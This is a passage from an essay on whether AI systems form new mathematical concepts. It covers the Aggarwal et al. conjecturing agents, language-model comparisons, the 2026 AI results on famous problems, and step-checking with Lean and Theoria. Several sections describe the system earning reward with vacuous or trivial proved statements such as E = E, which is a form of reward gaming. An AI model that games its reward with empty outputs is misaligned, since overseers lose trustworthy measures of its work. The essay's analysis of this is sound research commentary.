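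This is a fair description of what they did, but the work falls well short of Harris's terms. He objected to ready-made constructions, and the rank and nullity of an incidence matrix are both ready-made. Adding many irrelevant quantities to the eight would show how much the choice of those eight helped.

### Two agents and a prover

The system has two agents, which learn by trial and error to increase a reward. Neither is a language model.

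The conjecturing agent writes statements by symbolic regression, a search for formulas that fit data. It can use the eight quantities, the signs +, −, × and =, and the logical words "and", "not" and "implies". In the first of two rounds, several searches each fit a short formula, such as V − E + F = 2, to part of the data. In the second, another search combines these formulas into one logical statement. The agent learns how to set up the searches, for example how many short formulas to ask for and which symbols to favour.

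The skeptical agent can adjust the weight λᵢ of each surface i, and a statement's score on the data is the weighted share of surfaces for which it is true. If three spheres have weight 1 and two tori have weight 0, V − E + F = 2 gets a perfect score of 1. If the agent then raises the tori to weight 1, the score falls to 3/5. Most surfaces start an episode with weight 0, and Aggarwal and colleagues compare this to Euler's position, since he saw no tori. Giving a surface weight 0 is rather like monster-barring, except that the agent can undo it at the next step.

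Handwritten code then translates the statement into Lean, and a prover tries to prove it from a fixed list of premises. The provability score is

ρ(s) = 1 if the prover finds a proof of s within the time limit, and 0 otherwise.

For spheres and tori, the premises were b₀ = 1, b₂ = 1 and the rank–nullity theorem for each matrix. The prover was either Lean Copilot, which uses a language model, or a fixed script of algebra tactics that could prove any correct statement of this kind. The choice of prover made no qualitative difference.

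An episode lasts for at most 50 statements. It ends early when a statement passes the provability threshold and some simple checks against trivial results. The conjecturing agent then receives its largest reward, and the skeptical agent an equally large penalty. Until then, the conjecturing agent gets a small reward for longer statements, with length as a crude stand-in for complexity. The skeptical agent is meant to oppose it so that an easy statement doesn't end the episode too soon.

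This could lead to b₁. V − E + F = 2 and n₁ = r₂ (that is, b₁ = 0) are both false for tori, so each scores 0 on its own. But "if n₁ = r₂, then V − E + F = 2" follows from the premises and scores 1, and it is also longer. So the reward favours statements that connect the two quantities over statements that contain only one of them.

Unlike OProver's loop, which revises the proof of a fixed statement, this one keeps the method of proof and revises the statement, which is much closer to what Lakatos described. However, the agent learns only whether the proof succeeded. When Cauchy's argument about continuous functions fails in Lean, the author sees a specific unproved goal that suggests uniform convergence. A score of 0 doesn't show where the proof failed, so the agent can't do lemma-incorporation, in which the failed step supplies the new condition.

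### Removing one part at a time

To see what each part contributes, Aggarwal and colleagues removed parts of the system and counted how often the remaining statements contained V − E + F or b₁. The results for spheres and tori, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, are:

| Version | Statements | With b₁ (%) | With V − E + F (%) | Proved statements with either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 410 | 5.67 [4.5, 7.22] | 2.47 [1.07, 4.1] | 12.72 [9.83, 16.83] |
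| Full system, noisy proof score | 750 | 1.99 [1.19, 2.93] | 1.15 [0.51, 1.78] | 7.84 [1.85, 16.22] |
| No reward for provability | 750 | 3.24 [2.28, 4.26] | 2.44 [1.62, 3.34] | 7.02 [5.23, 8.86] |
| No skeptical agent | 389 | 4.63 [3.07, 6.18] | 2.39 [0.81, 4.21] | 5.90 [3.52, 8.87] |
| Regression alone | 750 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rate for b₁ is 1.75 times as high with the provability reward as without it, and the two intervals do not overlap. This is the best evidence in the paper that proof feedback helps. On this dataset, only the full system produced a statement relating V − E + F to the Betti numbers, which was the actual task.

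V − E + F appears in about 2.4% of statements with or without the reward. Aggarwal and colleagues see a parallel with history, since people noticed V − E + F by counting, whereas b₁ came from attempts to explain why the count varies. The parallel is suggestive, but b₁ is also simpler to write than V − E + F in the symbols provided, because it needs two quantities instead of three.

The full system's 5.67% is about 23 statements out of 410, and the 3.24% without the proof reward is about 24 out of 750. A mathematician reading the output would find about as many statements with b₁ either way, but would have less to read with the proof reward.

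The evidence for the skeptical agent is weaker. Without it, b₁ still appears in 4.63% of statements, and the interval overlaps heavily with the full system's. The agent seems to make the search more varied, since the full system produced 522 different short formulas in 410 statements, compared with 278 in 389 statements without the agent. Its clearest benefit is in the last column, where the intervals of 9.83 to 16.83 and 3.52 to 8.87 do not overlap.

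For the noisy version, Aggarwal and colleagues added random errors to the proof score and lowered the threshold, to imitate a setting where proof is less certain. This version did worse on b₁ than the one with no provability reward at all (1.99% against 3.24%), though the intervals overlap slightly. They write that even "infrequent or corrupted proofs had a large impact", but that is true only in comparison with regression alone, which also differs from the noisy version in other ways, such as picking its settings at random and never learning. The largest gain in the table comes from adding learning, and the version without a provability reward had already achieved it with rewards only for length.

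### Harder surfaces

Aggarwal and colleagues then varied the data. One dataset adds Klein bottles, which are closed surfaces with no inside or outside and have b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. The full system used Betti numbers much more often on this dataset. They think this is because b₂ now varies while b₀ stays at 1, which makes b₂ easier to pick out.

Another dataset includes surfaces in several separate pieces, so b₀ = 1 and b₂ = 1 no longer always hold, and the only premises left are the two rank–nullity equations. The provability reward still improved most of the measures, and the full system again completed the task. One of its statements amounts to the claim that if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁. A sphere and a separate torus together are an example, since V − E + F and all three Betti numbers equal 2. Aggarwal and colleagues say that this result essentially meets Harris's challenge. It is their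 strongest result because nobody supplied the value of any Betti number, though the system was still given the ranks and nullities from the start.

The largest dataset did better than the dataset of spheres and tori on some measures, but by less than the dataset with Klein bottles did. Changing the learning algorithm's settings mostly left the rates within their confidence intervals.

### What the successful statements say

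The system never defines b₁ or gives it a name. It writes expressions, and Aggarwal and colleagues decide which ones amount to a Betti number. For example, one successful statement for spheres and tori reads

n₁ + 1 = F implies V − E + F ≠ 0.

Because b₂ = 1 is a premise, F = r₂ + 1, so the condition n₁ + 1 = F is equivalent to b₁ = 0. This reading is correct, but it takes someone who knows homology to see it. The conclusion is also weaker than Euler's formula, since it says only that the total is not 0, while the premises imply that it is 2. Aggarwal and colleagues accept any relation between the two notions, which is reasonable because one idea can take many symbolic forms. This works well for a known concept, but if the concept were unknown, nobody would know which of the 410 statements to look at.

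Some of the proved statements are vacuous in the same way as the theorems about wedged numbers. One requires both F = n₁ − n₂ and r₂ = n₁. Given the premises, b₁ would then have to be both 2 and 0, so no surface meets both conditions.

Another statement, from the dataset with Klein bottles, is among the four that Aggarwal and colleagues list as completing the task. It says that V − E + F is not 0 if b₁ = 0 and b₂ × F = b₂. A triangulated surface has more than one face, so the second condition forces b₂ to be 0. The statement is true and mentions the right quantities, but it applies to nothing in the data, because none of the spheres, tori, Klein bottles or combinations of them has b₁ and b₂ both equal to 0. Removing the second condition would give a better theorem, because b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 0 already make V − E + F equal to 1 + b₂, which is at least 1. However, the shorter statement earns a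 smaller reward.

The opposite mistake also occurred in the dataset with separate pieces, where the system wrote b₀ = b₂ and the prover gave it 0. The equation does not follow from rank–nullity, but it is true of any collection of spheres and tori, because each piece adds 1 to both numbers. It is a simple case of Poincaré duality, one of the central theorems about homology. Aggarwal and colleagues list it among the system's failures. A person who saw the equation hold for every surface in the data would probably have looked for a proof, which would have required facts about surfaces that the premises left out.

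### Language models on the same data

Referees suggested a comparison with other systems, so Aggarwal and colleagues gave the spheres and tori to five language models as rows of numbers. In six prompts, they gave mild hints and asked for a formula that the model found mathematically interesting. In a seventh, they suggested thinking of "invariants of shape encoded in the algebraic relations of the columns". Each model tried each prompt ten times, five of them with access to Python, which did not help. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it recognised that the numbers describe a surface through its chain complex (the matrices linking faces, edges and vertices) and mentioned homology through the Euler characteristic or Betti numbers.

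| Model | Six mild prompts | Prompt with a strong hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12 of 60 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0 of 60 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 60 | 1 of 10 |

(A breakdown by prompt in the appendix adds up to 14 successes for Fable 5.2, not 12, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

Fable 5.2's successful answers were very good. In one, it identified the chain complex of a sphere or torus, listed the Betti numbers, and derived V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂. In 7 of 70 attempts, Opus 4.8 read the numbers as neighbouring fractions in a sequence from number theory. Astra is an outstanding solver of research problems but failed even with the strong hint, so Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that skill at solving problems doesn't necessarily come with every other kind of mathematical intelligence.

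That conclusion may be right, but the comparison with their own system is uneven. The language models had to explain what the numbers meant, whereas the system only had to write an expression that a person could interpret. One of Astra's answers to the strong hint says that every row has the form

(3t, 2t, t + s + 1, 3t, t + s, 2t − 1, 2t − s, 1), where s is 1 or −1.

This describes the dataset exactly. The columns are E, F, V, E, r₁, r₂, n₁ and n₂, so V − E + F is s + 1 and b₁ is 1 − s, and the two always add up to 2. Astra's formula therefore implies everything in the system's statement about n₁ + 1 = F, and much more, but it counted as a failure because it did not mention topology. In another attempt, Astra pointed out that x₃ − x₁ + x₂ has the form of the Euler characteristic and is always 0 or 2, which counted as a partial success. Astra had six partial successes with the strong hint.

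Aggarwal and colleagues partly answer this by checking whether the failed outputs at least contained a linear relation between V − E + F and the Betti numbers. Only one did, so the models seldom wrote the relation down, even when their formulas implied it. But a model could give only one answer per attempt, while the system wrote hundreds of statements after training, about 94% of which did not contain b₁. The instructions also asked only for a formula that was true of a substantial portion of the data, so it seems harsh of Aggarwal and colleagues to fault Opus 4.8 for a formula that was not true of all of it.

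All five language models had learned about homology in training, so none of them could discover it. The older models predate the March version of the paper, but Aggarwal and colleagues report that later models could mostly recall details of it, so Fable 5.2 may have succeeded partly because it had read about this experiment. The language models also had no prover to respond to, so the comparison cannot show whether proof feedback would have helped them. Testing that would require putting a language model in the place of the conjecturing agent and running it with and without the provability reward.

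### Why provability was a useful guide here

Aggarwal and colleagues argue more broadly that several simple processes, each with its own narrow goal, can together produce a "surprisingly well-aligned" sense of what is interesting in mathematics. Nobody told the system that homology was interesting, but its reward for long, provable statements led it to the concept.

A theoretical result gives reason to doubt that this will carry over to larger settings. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, model a generator that has a perfect proof checker and tries to produce valuable statements, knowing only the examples of value in the existing literature. They prove that the checker does not widen the range of cases in which the generator can learn to produce the valuable statements and nothing else. With the checker, it produces trivial statements in place of false ones. For example,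 a short script of theirs produced a verified identity that contains π, the golden ratio and the zeta function but reduces to 1 + 1 = 2.

They also show that a generator sometimes has to keep producing trivial statements to find more of the valuable ones. Suppose the literature records a fraction α of all valuable statements. In their hardest family of cases, a generator that produces only finitely many trivial statements can cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones, while one that may produce infinitely many can reach 1 − α/2. If α is one half, these limits are 25% and 75%. The trivial statements can become very rare, with about 1,000 in the first million outputs. These results hold in the limit, under worst-case assumptions, and the formal language stays fixed throughout, so they don't apply to new definitions.

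The Cambridge experiment doesn't contradict them. Its provability score was a useful guide to value because people had already chosen eight quantities that encode homology, surfaces that differ in their homology, and premises that imply few other long statements. Even then, the system produced E = E. If it had all of Mathlib as its vocabulary and premises, it could earn a reward for long provable statements with a huge number of worthless theorems.

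The reward also favours different theorems from those mathematicians tend to single out. Gangloff found that shared preferences account for most of what can be predicted about which theorems people mark as main results, put on lists or name. These preferences favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to the statement and draw on several subfields. The conjecturing agent earns more for longer statements, and one short script proves all the correct ones. The agent therefore probably did not acquire any general sense of what mathematicians find interesting, though it did learn to find one interesting thing in a small space.

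Aggarwal and colleagues call the work a proof of principle. They say their prover is rudimentary, their regression software is not ideal for mathematics, and the task covers only one form of homology. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no score with a richer measure of provability and using a much stronger prover with hand-checked definitions and background theorems. Aggarwal and Kim are now working with Djordje Mihajlovic on an experiment of this kind about three-dimensional spaces.

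## Have the strongest AI systems produced new concepts or only new proofs?

Aggarwal and colleagues tested their system on a concept that mathematicians already had. The strongest AI systems have solved famous open problems, and any of those solutions could contain a new concept. But a solution can also rest on a clever idea without defining a new concept, or exhibit a new object that meets an old definition, as the picture frame met Legendre's definition of a polyhedron.

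In each of these four cases from 2026, mathematicians had settled the statement long before an AI system worked on it.

| Problem | Dates from | What the solution provides | Check in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture (May) | 1946 | Sets of points that refute it | After mathematicians had checked the proof |
| Complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere (August) | 1947 | The structure | After the announcement |
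| Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations with a force (September) | 2000 | A fluid flow that breaks down | Released with the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | 1859 | A proof that it is true | The proof came out as Lean code |

### Points at distance 1

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. He started from a square grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. Using 1105 = 65 × 17 gives 32 neighbours. Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number but requires a much larger grid, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every δ > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large.

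OpenAI (2026) ran a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model disproved this one. The disproof builds on a standard description of the grid points as Gaussian integers a + bi. In this number system 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair gives four products, and multiplying these by 1, −1, i and −i gives the 16 neighbours. Erdős added more primes within this number system. The model's construction instead uses the same primes in larger and larger number systems, where each prime splits into more and more pairs of factors. The number of choices and the number of points then both grow exponentially with the size of the system, so the number of neighbours is a fixed power of n.

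Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, simplified the argument until it needed only one prime, such as 101. They trace its ingredients to earlier work, including Golod and Shafarevich's proof that suitable number systems exist and a similar counting step used by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The proof defines no concept that number theorists lacked. Its novelty is the decision to let the number system grow. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that this is easy to miss because taking more and more points from any single larger system gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He had thought of using growing ones but found them too intimidating to pursue.

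The idea seems to have been within reach of the existing literature. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that its system, which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, arrived at the same central construction in 15 rounds of exploration without internet access.

Others quickly took up the result. Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014, and a June paper, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), was aimed at finding better explicit values. Terence Tao published an essay in July that "digests" the constructions. Formal checking came after people had accepted the proof. The Lean version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) is 14,831 lines long and assumes two older theorems.

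### A complex six-dimensional sphere

A complex structure on a space labels the points in each patch with lists of complex numbers, so that where two patches overlap, complex-differentiable functions convert one set of labels into the other. The ordinary sphere has such a structure. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which other spheres do, and within a few years mathematicians had ruled out all but the six-dimensional one.

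On 23 August Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 108-page manuscript that Claude had produced under his direction. It constructs a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. The construction attaches a four-dimensional torus to every point of an ordinary sphere except three, then fills the three gaps in different ways. The resulting six-dimensional space must have the same homology as a sphere, meaning that every loop or closed surface inside it must be a boundary. Two of the fillings depend on whole numbers m and n, and *Complex structures on S⁶* (Engel 2026) shows that the homology is right if 4m + 3n is 1 or −1, for example with m = 1 and n = −1. Theorems from the 1960s then imply that the space is the six-dimensional sphere.

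The sphere with this structure is a new object, but it satisfies Hopf's definition, and the methods for filling the gaps are decades old. Engel found the geometry "somewhat obscured" in the manuscript, which describes each torus by a matrix of functions. With ChatGPT's help, he rebuilt the object from a standard kind of surface and one repeated translation, and he checked the mathematics himself.

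Others mostly followed Engel's version. Wenfei Liu and Sönke Rollenske (2026), in *Yet Another Family of Complex Structures on S⁶*, found more examples while trying to understand the construction. They say they found them more through luck than systematic search. Viaclovsky (2026), in *Combs and complex structures on the six-sphere*, constructed a complex six-sphere for every whole number k ≥ 12 whose structure can vary in at least 8k − 8 independent directions (88 for k = 12). He credits the main ideas to himself and says he developed them in a long dialogue with ChatGPT 6 Astra. His paper is dated 7 October, about six weeks after Alpöge's announcement.

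Nobody had found the structure earlier partly because a 1998 paper by Campana, Demailly and Peternell contains a false theorem that excludes it. The obstacle was this error rather than an unsuitable definition, and an attempt to formalize the theorem would probably have exposed the error.

Boris Alexeev of OpenAI proved a version of the new theorem in Lean. Kakaes's *Transformation*, a column in Quanta Magazine, quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who warned in September that the work of understanding Alpöge's proof and its connection to the formal one had only just begun.

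### Fluids and the zeta function

It is much harder to tell what the other two solutions contain. OpenAI's agents proved that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a suitable outside force can make a fluid's speed infinite in finite time. Kakaes counts this as the solution of a Millennium Prize problem. Shurui Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, replies that the version without a force is more interesting and that people expected it to be much harder. The official wording of the prize problem does allow a force in a disproof, so both have a point. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the version without a force.

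The origin of OpenAI's approach is also disputed. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Because the written proof is mostly incomprehensible, outsiders can't easily tell whether it contains a concept worth reusing or, if so, who came up with it.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. Liu reports that the method extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. A method that extends this way probably contains an idea more general than a trick, but anyone who wants to name that idea will first have to extract it from the code and the note.

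A more modest result from August is easier to judge. According to Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function along the way and offered to write it up. Nobody had given it that exact theorem to prove. Two mathematicians studied the write-up while Claude and another staff member produced a Lean version. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one.

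### Does AI only search in a fixed vocabulary?

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) gives a general reason to expect proofs without new concepts. Its main example is an old puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Someone who only tries arrangements learns almost nothing from each failure. But the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists.

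Asvin G. defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search. An implicit concept, such as a chess player's sense that a position is dangerous, changes only which moves the solver tries first. An explicit concept, such as the colouring, adds moves that were not available before. He argues that current systems rely on implicit concepts and that their vocabulary stays fixed while they work on any one problem. AlphaProof, for example, searches within Lean's fixed framework.

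Asvin G.'s essay predates the four results, and the unit distance disproof poses a problem for its argument. Alon and colleagues quote the model's reasoning as it turns from arrangements of points to algebra: "Number fields deserve a closer look." The model then searched through towers of number systems, where each step settled far more than trying another arrangement would have. This closely resembles the move from placing dominoes to counting colours in the chessboard puzzle. Asvin G. could answer that the model had already learned about number fields in training, but people who solve the chessboard puzzle also already know about colours.

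His other main example is harder to match. The people of Königsberg wondered whether they could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once in a single walk. Euler noticed that a walker who enters a landmass must also leave it, so every landmass except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. All four landmasses had an odd number, so no such walk exists. The number of bridges at a landmass became the degree of a vertex, a notion used in much of graph theory. None of the four solutions is known to contain a new notion of that kind, although the two longest proofs may contain one that nobody has found yet.

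### First Proof and "just plow ahead"

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a test of AI systems consisting of ten problems from their current research. The algebraic geometer Daniel Litt estimated that all the attempts together had solved six to eight of them. Litt also wrote, in a passage David Bessis quotes in *The fall of the theorem economy*, that human authors often develop useful objects and terms to capture what they are doing, "while the models usually just plow ahead".

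One of Liu's case studies, on matroids, fits this description closely. Matroids are abstract patterns of dependence like those among a set of vectors, and each has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. One conjecture is that all the zeros of these polynomials are real. A weaker one is that their coefficients are log-concave, meaning that the square of each coefficient is at least the product of its two neighbours. The polynomial 1 + x + x² meets the weaker condition but has no real zeros, so a counterexample to the first conjecture may not be a counterexample to the second.

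Liu's team gave only the first conjecture to Rethlas, an agent they had built, and it found a counterexample in just under five hours. Mathematicians then turned its construction into a general method, interpreted it geometrically and used it to refute the weaker conjecture as well. The agent had done none of this later work, but nobody had asked it to.

The manuscript on the six-sphere shows the same pattern. Claude's proof was enough to settle Hopf's question, but Engel supplied the description that others could extend. Litt's view had softened by May. He called the unit distance disproof "clever and natural" and the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. But he added that many people in his field work on programs, which are long efforts to build a theory, rather than single problems, and that AI had so far had minimal impact there.

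### Definitions as the hard part

Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks theorems were never the main product of mathematics. The theorem he ranks as his second best took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. One of those definitions later became a key ingredient in his proof of a well-known conjecture about reflection groups. That proof made his reputation, but he considers the definitions the greater achievement.

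Bessis argues that rewarding only theorems used to work well enough because proving a big conjecture required a new concept. AI systems can now produce such proofs without new concepts. The unit distance result supports his argument, since it settled one of Erdős's favourite problems with concepts that number theorists already had.

However, solving a famous problem has never reliably required a new concept. Litt points out that Zeev Dvir solved the Kakeya problem over finite fields, and Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture, with short, clever arguments and no new theory. He says such cases have been rare, but he expects AI to uncover many more. If he is right, some famous problems were easier than their reputation suggested, and a person could also have solved them without a new concept.

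*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) sorts AI results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and says that no AI system had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The six-sphere result, which the essay doesn't mention, does not overturn this claim because it also used known techniques.

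### What mathematicians learned

A result can improve understanding without introducing a new definition. Bloom asks whether an AI proof has taught us something new about the problem, and for unit distances his answer is "a moderated yes", because the disproof shows that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than people suspected. He also expects some disappointment, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required new geometric tools, whereas the counterexample introduced none. Avigad and colleagues, who otherwise criticize the AI companies, single out the unit distance result and the August work on the zeta function as contributions to understanding that others then built on.

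Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests measuring how much insight a proof takes by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient sequence of hints has k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because the expert could instead try every possible sequence. For 20 bits, there are about a million sequences. For the unit distance conjecture, the first hint might be "look for a counterexample", which is only one bit but valuable because almost everyone believed the conjecture. Sawin suggested a later hint, to use number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole sequence is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s solution of the related distinct distances problem, which needed several surprising ideas.

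On this measure a new concept should require a long hint, because the hint can't refer to a notion that nobody has defined. Gowers does not think this will protect mathematicians for long. He guesses in a footnote that AI will soon become very good at formulating definitions and building theories.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks that a group with their expertise would have found the counterexample if it had spent as much time looking for one as it spent studying the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. If she is right, the model contributed mainly by doing the search, which is valuable but is not a new concept.

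### Famous problems come with settled definitions

The four solutions leave the definitions unchanged, but this may be due more to the problems than to the AI systems. A problem becomes famous by staying open for decades while people agree on what it means. Nobody doubted what "distance" or "complex structure" meant, and no failed proof had given mathematicians a reason to change the definitions. Euler's formula was different because people were still arguing over what a polyhedron was.

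AI developers add to this selection. Litt describes the most productive method as "trawling through entire problem lists". Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia worked through 700 of Erdős's problems and solved four without help, and Liu reports that OpenAI's October manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems. On such a list, success means proving or refuting the statement as given. A system that said a problem used the wrong definition and proposed a better one would count as having failed. So these results, which include no revised definitions, are weak evidence either way about whether AI systems can revise them.

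Solving a problem with settled definitions can still complicate other problems. Friedrich Hirzebruch asked for a classification of the complex structures on complex projective 3-space, a standard six-dimensional space. A routine operation at one point of a complex six-sphere produces such a structure, so Viaclovsky's examples show that any classification must now include families with arbitrarily many independent parameters. Geometers may respond by restricting the question, as Möbius did with polyhedra, or by finding a quantity that organizes the new examples, as the genus did. Engel has already taken a step toward the second. He observes that his recipe works far more generally, asks which six-dimensional spaces it can produce, and has written a program to compute their homology.

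### Definitions that AI systems wrote

Tasks that ask for a definition are a better test of whether AI systems can write one. Liu describes such a task about matroids. Some matroids come from vectors, and each of these has an associated geometric space with a tangent class, which records how the directions in the space twist. Other matroids don't come from vectors and have no such space. The task was to define a tangent class for every matroid so that it agrees with the geometric one where that exists, satisfies a standard formula for dimensions, and obeys certain inequalities.

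Ronnie Cheng had just solved this problem and delayed posting his paper so that Liu's team could try their systems on it. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress, and three runs of Rethlas produced drafts that failed its own checks. Danus, a larger system in which several agents share a growing collection of checked facts, succeeded in about five days. It established 3,157 facts, of which the main theorem needed 499. This counts as concept formation, of the kind where a wider definition has to recover the old cases. But people had already written the requirements, and writing them is much of what Bessis means by sensing that a theorem should exist.

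In the second case, the system did more of the work. Henry Bosch and Alec Shelley were studying two problems, one about balanced networks of geodesics, which are locally shortest paths, and one about billiards with point particles. Bosch suggested that the two might fit a common framework. Claude Fable 5.1 on its own had failed to find one. Pharos, the successor to Danus, worked for 30 to 60 minutes and wrote a manuscript that treats both problems under one definition in the language of Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of the laws of motion. The definition of "collision systems" came from Pharos, though a person chose the name. Bosch and Shelley then spent several days simplifying the proof.

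Liu helped build these systems and chose the examples, and the notes give no failure rate for similar attempts. The definition of collision systems is too recent for anyone to know whether others will use it. Still, it is a clearer example of a new definition than anything known from the four famous results, and it came from a system that does not use Lean to check its work. In both Danus and Pharos, another language model reviews each proof, and Liu says that Danus's reviewer occasionally accepts a wrong one.

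## Should every step be checked, or only the final result?

AlphaProof cannot take a step in a proof unless Lean accepts it, whereas Danus and Pharos wrote their new definitions without Lean. The timing of the check matters most while definitions are still changing, because Lean can check a step only once every term in it has a definition.

### Four ways to use a checker

AlphaProof uses Lean to check each proof step immediately. A Lean proof starts with the theorem as its only goal, and each tactic closes a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. *ProofBridge* (2025) explains that Lean can apply tactics one at a time and return either the new goals or an error that identifies the faulty tactic. AlphaProof searches the tree of possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate which branches are worth pursuing. No branch contains an invalid step, but many never lead to a complete proof.

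A system can also let false statements through and use proof only as a reward. The conjecturing agent in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment worked this way, and rewarding provable statements made b₁ appear more often. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that such rewards typically depend only on whether the complete proof succeeds. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds a score for each tactic, because Lean's error log shows which tactics failed, and the rest are sound. If only the last of 20 tactics fails, the proof scores 0, but training can still credit the other 19. However, a sound step may be pointless, such as proving that 1 = 1.

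Google DeepMind's Aletheia explores freely, writing long proofs in ordinary mathematical language and leaving the check to the end. Most of these proofs fail. Zhang and colleagues cite DeepMind's count, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". The final check can be formal, as it was for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

LeanMarathon, the system that Zhang and colleagues built for formalizing whole papers, starts from a formal outline called a blueprint. One agent writes all the definitions and statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of every proof and an ordinary-language version beside each statement. Lean checks that the outline is well formed. Agents called Workers then write the missing proofs in parallel, starting with lemmas that don't depend on unproved ones. The Liquid Tensor team similarly stated the properties of Ext before defining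 it.

A Worker first compares its lemma with the ordinary-language version and with the later results that need it. It then looks for a counterexample among small or extreme cases before attempting a proof. In one case, a Worker put particular values into an estimate and got 1 ≤ 0, which showed that the hypotheses were wrong. In another, the problem was that Mathlib gives an infinite sum of real numbers the value 0 if it doesn't converge, so the formal upper bound on one sum held trivially whenever the sum diverged. The system fixed this by adding convergence as a condition.

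### Auditing steps in ordinary language

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, July 2026) describes a system of the same name that checks each step of arguments nobody has formalized, without using a proof assistant. A language model rewrites a proposed solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established and what it still has to find. Every step needs one justification, which can be a citation, a calculation or the text of the problem. Other language models then judge whether that justification accounts for the entire change from one state to the next.

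For example, a calculation can turn 2x + 3 = 7 into x = 2, but it cannot divide by an unknown quantity unless an earlier step has shown that the quantity isn't 0. A new state may be true and still fail the audit, because the judges check only whether the stated justification covers every change. A hidden premise should therefore show up as an unexplained change. If a step still fails after a limited number of repairs, Theoria gives no answer.

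Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level questions, many of them mathematical. The underlying solver answered 83.8% of them correctly. Theoria certified 105 of the solver's answers, and 96 of those (91.4%) matched the answer key. Simpler methods did just as well. Two language models each gave every answer a single confidence score, and of the 105 answers each model scored highest, 97 were correct for one model and 98 for the other.

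On 95 proofs with one planted error each, the audit of separate steps caught 90 errors, and a judge that read each proof as a whole caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden premises, where the audit caught 29 of 32 and the judge caught 20. The two methods tied on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. Hidden premises are the most relevant category here, since Cauchy's arguments about polyhedra and continuous functions both contained one.

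A follow-up with cheaper open models is less encouraging. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, ran Theoria on 100 graduate-level science questions, three times each. It certified 35% of the attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were correct, compared with 56.3% of the solver's first answers. Asking the solver each question eight times and keeping only the cases where its answers mostly agreed took about the same number of output tokens. At the same coverage, 82.9% of the answers kept this way were correct, and the sample is too small to distinguish the two methods.

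In another test, 52 of the 88 problems that ran to completion never reached a judge, because the system failed to turn the solution into a valid chain of steps. Gupta and colleagues also gave the certified arguments to outside language models, which accepted only 61 to 68% of them. Neither people nor a proof assistant have settled whether the rejected arguments are valid. The auditor that read all 105 cases rejected the reasoning in 25 where the answer was correct, so correct answers are weak evidence of correct arguments.

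### Errors compound

One argument for checking early is that the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If each step of a 100-step argument independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise it to 95%, the error rate would have to fall to about one step in 2,000.

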